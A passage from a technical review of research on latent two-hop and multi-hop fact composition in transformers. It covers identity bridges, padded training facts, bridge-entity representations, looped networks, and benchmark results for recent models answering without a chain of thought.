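where p is the number of bits in each number, d is the width of the network and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. The proof assumes that where the network directs its attention doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound is too loose to explain the scores. For a network as wide as GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, it would require a second layer only after more than a million hops.

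### The identity bridge

The ratio and the order of training both concern two-hop examples, but in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu asked whether a model needs such examples at all. They noticed that in experiments on symbols, nothing requires the network to treat Ben as the same entity when he is an answer ("Ann, brother, Ben") and when he is a subject ("Ben, birth city, Leeds"), so it can learn the two facts with unrelated features. Their identity bridge, the name-repeating task mentioned earlier, adds a training line such as "Ben, Ben" for each bridge entity.

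In the simplest setting, each person has one first-hop relation and each bridge entity has one second-hop relation. Models trained on single facts and identity bridges, with no two-hop examples, answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. This held for GPT-2 and for small networks in the style of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When Lin, Chen and Xu kept the identity bridge for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy fell in proportion. Accuracy also fell steadily as they increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine.

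Those who hold this view believe that the models linked the first entity directly to the answer instead of taking two hops. Training on "Ann, brother, Ben" makes the symbol for Ann raise the score of Ben. Training on "Ben, Ben" and "Ben, birth city, Leeds" makes the symbol for Ben raise the scores of both Ben and Leeds. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, tends to reuse such a pattern instead of learning a separate one for each entity, so Ann also comes to raise the score of Leeds. When a question includes the relation "birth city", that relation raises the scores of all cities, and Leeds gets the highest score.

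This explanation also accounts for the trouble with more relations. If Ann has a brother, a boss and a doctor, training links her to three birth cities, and a direct link from Ann doesn't show which person the question is about. Lin, Chen and Xu found further evidence by building a simplified network with only one layer, so that it had no later layer for a second look-up. It solved the simplest questions and lost accuracy at much the same rate as GPT-2. They also proved that identity bridges make this shortcut work in the simplest setting.

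Training may not always lead to the direct path. With very small initial weights or stronger weight decay, the standard networks did much better when there were many relations. In those networks, the internal state after "Ann, brother" also moved close to the state after "Ben", as one would expect if the network were identifying the brother.

Lin, Chen and Xu also looked for the shortcut in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned the models on single real-world facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel was born. When fine-tuning had enabled a model to answer the full question of where the novel's author was born, it had also made that city more probable after the incomplete prompt. When the model still got the full question wrong, the increase was slight. They take this pattern as a sign of a direct link from the novel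 to the city. But novels aren't born, so a model that can reason in two steps might well treat the prompt as a question about the author and give the same answer.

They also argue that pretraining already provides identity bridges by teaching models to copy names. That can't be enough, though, because Llama 3 8B can surely repeat the name "Hay" and still failed on the questions about Russ's spouse.

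### Single facts in the position of the second hop

Ye and colleagues found that a fact must have served as a second hop. Venuto and Venuto asked whether this requires a two-hop example, or whether a single fact could take that position by itself. The table shows the three kinds of training line, using the family from the earlier examples.

| Training line | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
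|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop example | Ann | brother | birth city | Leeds |
| Ordinary single fact | Ben | birth city | – | Leeds |
| Padded single fact | placeholder | Ben | birth city | Leeds |

In a two-hop example, the network works out at position 2 that the brother is Ben, then finds his birth city at position 3. An ordinary single fact never exercises this second step, because it has "birth city" in position 2 and nothing in position 3. The padded version adds a meaningless placeholder at the start, which the model isn't trained to predict. This moves Ben to position 2, where the network would have had to work him out in a two-hop example, and "birth city" to position 3.

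The main experiment used 200 entities with 20 facts each, and held out 5% of the 4,000 facts from the two-hop training examples. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on every fact as an ordinary single fact, on a padded version of each, and on about 48,000 two-hop examples that used only the remaining facts. There were about 12.6 two-hop examples for each fact that was not held out.

Accuracy on two-hop questions about held-out facts stayed near zero without the padded lines and rose to 100% with them. The improvement came late in training, as in other cases of grokking. The model had the usual design and had never seen a held-out fact in a two-hop example.

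Three further runs each removed one part of the training data:

- When only the held-out facts had padded versions, and the others did not, the model failed on the held-out facts. Putting a fact in the right position is therefore not enough.
- When all the other facts but only some of the held-out ones had padded versions, accuracy on held-out facts rose only part of the way.
- When the training data contained every padded fact but no two-hop examples, the model failed on all two-hop questions, including those about facts that were not held out.

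Venuto and Venuto conclude that the padded versions of the other facts connect the two kinds of training. The model learns from two-hop examples how to use those facts as second hops. Because it is also trained on them in the padded form, it can come to treat the two forms alike. What it learned from the two-hop examples then also helps it use a held-out fact in the padded form. The runs support this explanation well, although no one has looked inside these networks to check it.

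They also tested the identity bridge with no two-hop examples in the training data, and accuracy stayed at zero for all facts. Their data had 20 relations at each hop, while Lin, Chen and Xu used at most nine at the first hop and one at the second. The failure therefore fits the decline that Lin, Chen and Xu observed. The test doesn't show whether identity bridges would help a model that also trains on two-hop examples. That comparison would be fairer, since the padded facts also failed without two-hop examples.

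The method worked less well on a dataset as large as Wang and colleagues', with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Accuracy on held-out facts rose but had not reached 100% when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would with longer training. They attribute the slower learning to sparser data. Each entity still had 20 facts, but these now covered only a tenth of the relations instead of all of them. When only some held-out facts had padded versions, the model had no success on held-out facts in the larger dataset.

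### Must every fact appear in compositional text?

In Venuto and Venuto's main run, the model answered questions that joined two held-out facts, neither of which had appeared in any compositional example. This result shows that Karmim and colleagues' conclusion is too strong as a general rule about facts. They concluded from their experiments on held-out people that a model can combine facts only about people who appear in compositional text during pretraining. A two-hop example is one way to put a fact into the role of second hop, but there are others.

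Zhang and colleagues found another way to make facts usable in the second hop. They first trained their network normally, and it failed on held-out second hops. They then continued training only the upper layers, using just the held-out single facts, which they fed in as internal states from the middle of the network instead of as symbols. This trained the upper layers to look up a fact from the kind of input they receive in a two-hop question. Accuracy on the questions the network had failed improved substantially, again without any two-hop examples about those facts. At least in this network, the facts could still be made usable after the main training had finished.

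A weaker rule still holds, which is that the model needs many two-hop examples about some facts and needs every other fact in a form that exercises the same step. This is a much smaller demand on the training data, since Venuto and Venuto's 4,000 facts can form 80,000 two-hop questions but need only 4,000 padded lines.

It is less clear what this means for a new person. Venuto and Venuto held out facts at random, so an entity typically kept 19 of its 20 facts. The model had therefore seen almost every bridge entity in many two-hop examples and lacked practice with only one of that entity's facts. Karmim and colleagues held out every fact about half of the people. No one has tested padded facts on these held-out people, but they might do little, because Ye and colleagues found that a half-and-half split stopped a model from using even an unfamiliar first hop.

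It is also unclear what a padded fact would look like in ordinary language. In the experiments with symbols, the second relation is always in the same position, so one placeholder is enough to line everything up. In English, "Ann's brother" and "the man who married Ann's cousin" differ in length, and a question can put its parts in different orders. Venuto and Venuto accept that the exact format may not carry over. The indirect references to Copperton may be the nearest equivalent so far, since they too made a model recall a fact and use it in the same pass. They worked in pretrained models with tens of billions of parameters.

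These experiments do not settle whether the same data would work equally well in pretraining and in fine-tuning. Almost all of the models started from random weights and received every kind of example from the first step, so the experiments varied the data but not the timing. Their results still weaken the argument that fine-tuning fails because it comes late, since they show that a model can fail in pretraining for the same reasons. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with the invented relations "dax" and "wug", however, the order in which a model learned facts and their consequences did matter, even with identical data.

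Yao and colleagues come closest to testing whether the training stage matters, by comparing a pretrained GPT-2 with one trained from scratch. The pretrained version learned latent two-hop, three-hop and four-hop reasoning during fine-tuning, from about the same number of questions as the other version. So pretraining on web text didn't prevent the model from learning the skill later, but it also didn't greatly reduce the number of questions it needed. Yao and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from small differences between the two, because the networks encode word positions differently and each pretrained result comes from a single run. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards, and may have had little latent reasoning to build on.

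Yao and colleagues' fine-tuning was also far from the short stage that Allen-Zhu has in mind. It changed every weight and ran for 20,000 steps of at least 512 sequences each, so the model saw each two-hop question at least about 500 times. Balesni and colleagues' models saw each two-hop question in 30 wordings, once per wording. Yao and colleagues also tested only new combinations of facts that the training questions had already used, so their experiment doesn't show whether the pretrained GPT-2 could have used a fact that no training question had used any better than the network that started from scratch.

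## Why separately learned facts fail to connect inside the network

Changing the training text can make a fact usable in a two-hop question, but that doesn't show what goes wrong inside the network. One explanation is that the network stores the second fact below the layer where it identifies the bridge entity. Another is that it identifies the bridge entity but represents it in a form the second hop can't use. A third is that the network needs two copies of each fact, one for each hop, and training on single facts leaves it with only one. These explanations overlap but call for different remedies, some of which are easier to achieve by fine-tuning than others.

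### Identifying the bridge entity too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer problem in six pretrained models. They built 82,020 questions from the public database Wikidata, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the song's name or the word "performer". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

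To see when a model identified Lennon, they copied its internal state at the word "Imagine" into another prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever the copied state represented. This revealed the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions and 41% to 78% of the failed ones, depending on the model, so the first hop had worked in many of the failures. The bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the question.

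Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures by back-patching. They copied a word's internal state from a later layer to an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Suppose a model identifies Lennon in layer 20 but stores the name of his wife only in layer 12. Back-patching runs layer 12 again with Lennon already identified, so the model can retrieve her name. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first appeared, and the percentage of failed questions that back-patching repaired when applied at the end of the bridge's description or at the last word.

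| Model (layers) | Bridge appears, right answers | Bridge appears, failures | Repaired at description | Repaired at last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

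The repair rates are best cases, because a question counted as repaired if any choice of the two layers led to the right answer, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such choices. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which choice will work.

The repairs also have two possible explanations. Back-patching lets the model use facts from its lower layers again, but it also gives the model more layers in which to finish, so it would also help a model that had the right fact in its upper layers but ran out of layers. The timing of the first hop is only modest evidence for the layer explanation. The bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but the delay was three layers in Llama 3 8B and only a fraction of a layer in Llama 2 7B.

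Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by trying to put the facts about Russ and Hay in the right order across the layers. They first taught Llama 3 8B who was married to whom while changing only layers 0 to 12. They then taught it the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally trained all the layers on two-hop questions. They went through these stages twice so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier ones. The model still couldn't answer two-hop questions about the held-out couples without a chain of thought. The probability of the right answers rose slightly but stayed close to chance.

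They also argue that layer order cannot explain such a complete failure. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and the model should get about 50% of the questions right. The model should do even better if it stored some facts in several places.

This argument is weaker than the experiment, because facts may not be evenly scattered. If fine-tuning put every new fact in the same few layers, the second fact would nearly always come too early. The layer-by-layer training addresses that objection imperfectly. It made the model somewhat worse at recalling single facts, and training the upper layers on "Hay was born in Showing" doesn't ensure that they can use the fact when the question refers to Hay only as "Russ's spouse".

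### A bridge entity the second hop cannot read

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the network represents the person who links the two facts. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce an internal state that makes it write "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to recall the birthplace from the state it is in after reading "Hay". A two-hop question requires it to recall the birthplace from the first state instead, and nothing in the training makes the two states alike. A chain of thought removes the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it.

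They had already tried to force the first hop by adding a second term to the training objective:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux.

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, and c sets the weight of L_aux. L_aux applies to the output of layer 10 at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse". One version measures how badly the model would predict "Hay" if it converted this output directly into a word. The other measures how far the output is from the embedding of "Hay", the list of numbers that represents the name at the network's input.

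Neither version helped. The extra loss fell to zero in training, so the model learned to produce the right spouse for the couples in its two-hop examples, but the loss stayed near chance on held-out couples. The model had apparently memorised which name to produce for each training question instead of learning to look up spouses by layer 10. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the second hop would have worked, because the model never identified the spouse by that layer on the test questions. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the extra loss rewarded the model for identifying Hay but not for using Hay to find a birthplace.

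Shi found much better evidence for the mismatch in the experiments that used fine-tuning to change a person's country. After fine-tuning, Shi replaced the model's internal state at the phrase describing the country, in a single layer, with the state the model had before fine-tuning when it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank two-hop questions from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 54%, which is as good as its 51% on facts from pretraining. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

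This test is more convincing than back-patching because Shi didn't search for a different pair of layers for each question, and the wrong countries serve as a control. The test shows that the model could still make the second hop after fine-tuning and lacked only a usable form of the bridge entity. Before fine-tuning, the internal state near the end of the second hop was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to only 38%, even though the model could state the new fact almost perfectly.

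Shi's results also show that layer order matters. In Qwen 2.5, inserting a bridge entity worked in layers 2 to 10 but failed in late layers. Fine-tuning can teach a model to output the new country by changing its internal state near the output, which is too late for the second hop to use it. So the mismatch and the layer order may be partly the same problem.

The two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues used didn't help in Shi's experiments either. Qwen scored 29% with the first and 26% with the second, compared with 30% after plain fine-tuning. Both losses push the model's representation of the bridge entity towards the wrong target. One makes it resemble a word the model is about to write, and the other makes it resemble a word that has just entered the bottom layer, but a name the model has read resembles neither of these in the middle of the network.

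Shi's success covers only questions in which the bridge is a familiar entity and the second fact comes from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found a different problem when the second fact was held out. In a transformer trained on symbols, they replaced the bridge entity's state in a two-hop question with the same entity's state from another single fact. Early in training, this made the model fail. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly, even when the replacement came from a held-out fact. So the network had learned a shared representation of each bridge entity, but it still failed whenever the second fact was held out.

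### Identity examples in a simplified network

One possible remedy for the mismatch is the identity bridge: training examples in which a network receives "Ben" and must return "Ben". Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved in *Feature Resemblance* that such examples are both necessary and sufficient in a very simple network.

The network receives an entity and a relation. It trains on N first facts (Ann, brother → Ben), N second facts (Ben, birth city → Leeds) and N identity examples (Ben, identity → Ben). It is then tested on whether "Ann, birth city" leads to Leeds. With the identity examples, training reaches a point where the network makes no errors. Without them, its error rate stays at 1 − 1/N, no better than guessing, even after it has learned both kinds of fact.

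The proof depends on how similar Ann and Ben become inside the network. Let a and b be their embeddings and V the matrix that the attention step applies to them. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between Va and Vb:

cos(Va, Vb) = ⟨Va, Vb⟩ / (‖Va‖ ‖Vb‖).

With identity examples, "Ann, brother" and "Ben, identity" must both produce "Ben", so training gives Ann and Ben nearly the same direction and the cosine between them approaches 1. Whatever the network then learns about Ben's birth city also applies to Ann. Without identity examples, the cosine stays close to 0.

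The assumptions are strong:

- The network has a single attention step followed by a linear layer.
- All embeddings start at right angles to one another, so no two names resemble each other at first.
- Training adjusts the attention step first and then holds it fixed while adjusting the linear layer.
- The embeddings have many dimensions, and the initial weights and the learning rate are small.
- For the proof that identity examples are sufficient, they and the first facts must also appear more often than the second facts.

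Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2, training all its layers together as usual. The model answered 99.7% of the test questions with identity examples and none without them.

A more serious limitation is that the test question leaves out "brother". The network can answer by treating Ann as if she were Ben, which would fail if Ann had her own birth city. The theorem therefore describes the direct link from Ann to Leeds that Lin, Chen and Xu regard as a shortcut, not a network that identifies Ann's brother. Identity examples aren't necessary in general, since many of the transformers trained on symbols learned two-hop reasoning from two-hop examples without them. They aren't always sufficient either, as the failed test by Venuto and Venuto showed.

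Xu and colleagues also studied a related task, in which the model infers that one thing has a property because a similar thing has it. They proved that their network succeeds if it learns the similarity before the property but fails if it learns the similarity last. This failure is partly due to the proof's assumption that the second stage of training can't change the attention step. But GPT-2 also failed, scoring 0.7%, even though training could change all its layers.

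They repeated the test by fine-tuning pretrained models on sentences such as "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", then asking what a chair is. Qwen 3 8B scored 84% when trained on all the facts together, 75% when the sofa's category came last and 34% when the shared use came last. The models may have already learned in pretraining that chairs are furniture, so the scores alone mean little, but the gap suggests the order of facts matters within fine-tuning too.

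### Learning every fact twice

In the EleutherAI study *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested whether a network needs two copies of each fact by measuring how much information it had to store. They relied on an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a thoroughly trained transformer can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a network stores every fact twice, it should reach capacity at half as many facts.

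They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people. Each had 17 relations to other people, such as "mother" and "boss", and four properties, such as an employer. Everything was random, so the model couldn't guess one fact from another. With 1,000 people, naming someone's boss takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Leaving aside names and properties, three ways of answering two-hop questions would need very different amounts of storage per person:

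| Method | What the network stores | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Use one set of facts for both hops | 17 relations | about 170 |
| Keep a separate set for each hop | 17 relations, twice | about 340 |
| Memorise every two-hop answer | 17 × 17 answers | about 2,900 |

For simple one-hop questions, the total information in the data is

E = N log₂ N₀ + N Σ log₂ |Vₐ|,

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and |Vₐ| the number of possible answers for attribute a. The sum covers all 21 attributes. Storing every fact twice doubles the second term. To find how much of this a model has learned, Johnston and colleagues subtract its remaining prediction error, measured in bits. A model that answers perfectly has stored all of E, while one that guesses has stored none of the facts.

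For two-hop questions, they first have to estimate how well the model has stored each fact. If the model gets each hop right with probability p, it answers the whole question correctly about p² of the time, so they can estimate p from its two-hop answers. They then compute the stored information under each of the three methods and check which result is closest to 2 bits per parameter.

The experiments used small Llama-style networks, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, trained until they had almost stopped improving, typically after about 160 billion tokens. For models that answered directly, the results matched storing two sets of facts much better than they matched the other methods. Models that wrote out the intermediate person stored more than two sets would allow and approached the capacity expected with one.

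The measurement is rough. The networks in the one-hop runs held only about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2, and the two-hop results curved instead of following a straight line. Networks with 12 layers gave less consistent results than those with four. Johnston and colleagues also failed to find the intermediate person in the internal states of the models that seemed to reason in two hops. But a second copy would double most of the storage, so a 20% error wouldn't easily hide the difference.

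Their tests on new questions support the same conclusion. The models could answer two-hop questions absent from training, provided both facts had appeared in the right positions in other two-hop questions. They failed whenever the training questions left out any part of either hop, such as a particular person or person-relation pair. This happened even when the missing part was in the first hop, a case the transformers trained by Ye and colleagues could sometimes handle. The models here were much smaller and close to their storage limits, which may explain the difference.

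Limited capacity can also keep a network from learning to combine facts. When each person had only four relations, some small models began by memorising two-hop answers, filled their capacity and never switched methods. They barely learned the single facts and couldn't answer any new questions, although they had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts.

Zhang and colleagues propose that training on single facts doesn't create the second copy because it never gives the upper layers practice at combining a name with an attribute. Given "Ben, birth city", their eight-layer network had found Leeds by layer 5. A linear formula could predict its final state almost perfectly from its state at that layer, so the upper layers were only converting the answer into output. The formula worked much less well on two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine Ben with "birth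 city".

### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before answering. It can identify Ben on the first pass and look up his birthplace on the second, using the same stored facts. If the only problem is that facts are in the wrong layers or missing from the upper ones, looping should solve it.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, holding 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training examples. Neither a four-layer network that used its layers once nor an ordinary eight-layer network ever learned to combine the held-out facts. A four-layer network that used its layers twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes over the training data, and one that used them four times needed about 2,000. Success on held-out facts came long after the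 network had memorised its training examples, and only once it could answer almost all new questions about the other facts.

In the ordinary eight-layer network, the bridge entity was readable by about layer 5 when the facts were familiar. When the facts were held out, it was readable only from layer 7, and the correct final answer never became readable. This fits the layer-order explanation. The looped network avoided the problem because it could go through its layers again from the bottom. Looping also let the network reuse familiar facts many times. After training on chains of up to 12 hops, a network with eight loops could handle chains of up to 19 when Kohli and colleagues ran it for more loops.

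Looping did much worse in *DiscoLoop*, where Fu and colleagues used a harder test. They invented two separate groups of 500 entities and gave two-hop examples about only one group. After training, a looped network answered 71.1% of new questions about that group and 8.3% of questions about the other. They provided two two-hop examples per fact in the first group, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment, so the separate group may not account for all of the difference between the two experiments' results.

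After the first loop, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups, so that step worked. But the internal state only loosely resembled the entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. The second loop starts at the bottom layer, which normally receives embeddings, so its input was unfamiliar.

To test this, Fu and colleagues moved the state part of the way towards the embedding before the second loop:

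new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most probable entity.

With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, it approached 100% in both groups. These gains required neither further training nor telling the network which entity was correct. This is the clearest evidence that a network can store both facts, make them available at the right time and still fail because the bridge entity is in the wrong form.

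The target that worked here failed when Balesni and colleagues used it in Llama. The results are compatible because a second loop begins where embeddings enter, whereas an ordinary transformer makes its second hop in its middle layers.

Fu and colleagues then built the correction into a new design, also called DiscoLoop, which adds a blend of likely words' embeddings to the internal state between loops. It scored close to 100% on both groups of symbols. When they wrote the facts as simple English sentences, DiscoLoop scored about 95% on the held-out group, while an ordinary transformer scored about zero.

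Training a looped network on every token, as language models are trained, may undo this success. Most experiments on symbols, including these, train the network only to predict the answer. When Zhang and Chen trained on every token, an ordinary transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop all failed on almost every question with a held-out bridge entity. Their own looped design, Baton, passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an embedding. Two of its three versions succeeded almost perfectly when trained only on answers. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell again as the second hop deteriorated, although the model could still recall both facts.

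### What each cause implies for fine-tuning

If layer order were the only problem, developers could solve it by fine-tuning the lower layers on first-hop facts and the upper layers on second-hop facts, provided each fact had only one role, as it can in an experiment. In ordinary use, the same fact is the first hop of some questions and the second hop of others, so the network would need it in both sets of layers.

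A mismatch in the bridge entity is easier to repair after pretraining. Shi's extra loss repairs it with a LoRA and no two-hop examples, which is evidence against the idea that only pretraining can make a new fact usable. But the method depends on second hops that the model learned in pretraining. Hay's birthplace is also new, so the upper layers may have no birthplace to retrieve.

The need for two copies is harder to meet, because it applies to every new fact that will serve as a second hop. Training a model to combine facts about 450 couples wouldn't store the birthplaces of the other 243 where the second hop takes place. The training has to use each fact in its second-hop role, as training on the padded facts did. Zhang and colleagues retrained the upper layers after the main training, so the second copy doesn't have to come from pretraining. Pretraining may use well-known facts in the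 second-hop role, but a fact that appears once in a pretraining document may be no more usable than one added by fine-tuning.

Looping would remove the need for a second copy, but developers normally choose a network's design before pretraining. Fu and colleagues leave open whether continued pretraining could turn an existing model into a looped one.

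## Whether larger pretrained models gain the ability

If pretraining teaches latent two-hop reasoning, models with more pretraining should be better at it. A rising score on two-hop questions isn't enough to show this, because larger models also know more facts and would answer more questions correctly even if they combined facts no better. The compositionality gap corrects for this. Press and colleagues found in 2022 that the gap did not narrow as the GPT-3 models grew, because larger models improved faster on one-hop questions than on two-hop ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found a much narrower gap in the largest Llama 3 model than in the smallest. Balesni and colleagues left open how the ability scales with model size. Newer models are clearly better at it, but the reason is harder to establish.

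### Countries and years as bridge entities

SOCRATES, the dataset of shortcut-free questions described earlier, also excludes questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, so that models could not have memorised the pair. Its makers measured how often models answered correctly when they knew both facts.

The best models of 2024 succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, and about 5% of the time when it was a year. For example, a model might correctly give Scarlett Johansson's birth year and the location of every Summer Olympics, yet fail to immediately name the country that hosted the Games in the year she was born.

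One likely reason is that pretraining gives models more practice at using facts about countries as second hops than facts about years. Ordinary text often refers to a country indirectly, through a person or a city, and then discusses the country's language, food or government. Predicting such text requires using facts about countries as second hops. Text much more rarely refers to a year through somebody's birth and then mentions another event of that year. In the experiments on symbols by Ye and colleagues, a network could use a fact as a second hop only if training had included examples that used it that way.

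How models store the two kinds of fact may also matter. Many features of a person or place depend on the country, so working out the country early helps a model predict whatever text comes next. An exact birth year helps only when the model is about to write one. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could often give a birth year only after writing the month and day, which is too late for a second hop to use it. The scores fit both explanations, which could both be true.

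In the SOCRATES experiments, the ability also emerged during pretraining, so fine-tuning is not necessary for it, at least with some kinds of bridge entity. But the difference between countries and years is evidence against pretraining producing one general skill that works on every fact a model knows.

### Chains of numbers

Around January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions whose bridge entity is usually a number. For example, one question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The first step is to recall a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or the number of seats in a state legislature. The second step is to use that number to identify an element by its atomic number, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus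 the number. A third step might be to recall the state's motto or the winner's day of birth.

Greenblatt took several precautions against models answering correctly without two-step reasoning. Each template has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that can presumably guess sensibly, scored very low, which suggests that guessing rarely works. The facts come from unrelated subjects, so web pages are unlikely to combine them. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work almost as names. For example, "the 17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a model may treat the phrase as his name, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

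OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. The table gives the percentages for two newer models. "Filler" means that the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

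These scores suggest that models have improved most where they were weakest. In the questions about awards, the bridge entity is a year, and the best models of 2024 failed almost completely on questions of that kind in SOCRATES. A score of 60% is much higher, but the two tests use different questions and measures, so the exact gain is unknown.

The benefit of filler is surprising because the numbers contain no information about the question and the model writes no steps. The 300 numbers give the model more positions at which it can look up facts and combine them, but they add no layers, so the longest possible chain of operations stays the same. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Some failures may therefore occur because a look-up misses, in which case a second attempt in parallel can succeed.

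Network depth still seems to limit how many hops a model can make. If every hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would answer 36% of three-hop questions, close to its actual 34%. It would also answer about 22% of four-hop questions, but all the models scored at or near chance on those. We would expect such a sudden drop if the network identified the last bridge entity too late to use it, although the longer questions may also contain harder facts.

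Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service did not return, which would make the scores too high. The Claude results don't have these problems, and they are also well above GPT-4's.

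Better recall explains part of the differences between models. On a subset of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31% on the full set, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, down from 60%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini's much better recall of obscure facts about award winners. If so, Opus 4's lower score on the full set reflects how firmly it has stored the facts as much as how well it chains them.

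### Adding recalled numbers

Models are much better at adding two recalled facts than at using one to look up the other. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed a test of whether language models would keep struggling to combine facts. To pass, a model would have to be able, by 2026, to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

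On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler. When the models instead had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0%.

This difference matches the one between comparing and chaining facts in transformers trained on symbols, because a network can retrieve the two numbers at the same time but must add them before it can look up the element. The easier task also resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's questions that combine a fact with an operation. In 2023, GPT-4 could not answer questions about whether people were born in even-numbered months, so frontier models have since gained this ability, whichever stage of training it came from.

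### GPT-6 Astra

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better still. An informal test compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions, asking each question at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported that neither model used any reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

Four of the questions increase in difficulty. In the easiest, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other three require more steps to identify Belgrade.

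| Starting point | Astra, % right | Sol, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is a famous fact, so the fall from 62% to 20% suggests that the length of the chain makes the question hard. The lowest scores may be partly due to guessing, because most surnames have between four and nine letters and few elements are plausible answers. Twenty attempts at one question are also much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of twenty questions. Still, a model that could take only two hops would be very unlikely to get the first three questions right so often.

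Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which could let it look up facts stored in its lower layers a second time. But the added depth is apparently modest. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that current frontier models, including Astra, have a computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, much of the improvement since GPT-4 must come from better use of a similar depth.

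In an essay in the same article, Sebastian Raschka, a writer on machine learning, doubts that looping explains why Astra writes shorter chains of thought. His explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct. This applies to models that are free to write out their reasoning. It does not show whether looping helps when a model must answer without doing so, as in the questions about Belgrade.

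Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) offers a cleaner test of looping. It describes a research version of the model that can run its middle layers a varying number of times. The model's "no-CoT time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do without a chain of thought by how long they would take a person, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with, while its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve. The weights were the same throughout, so a model's unwritten reasoning can change without a change in what pretraining taught it.

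### A puzzle that newly pretrained models fail

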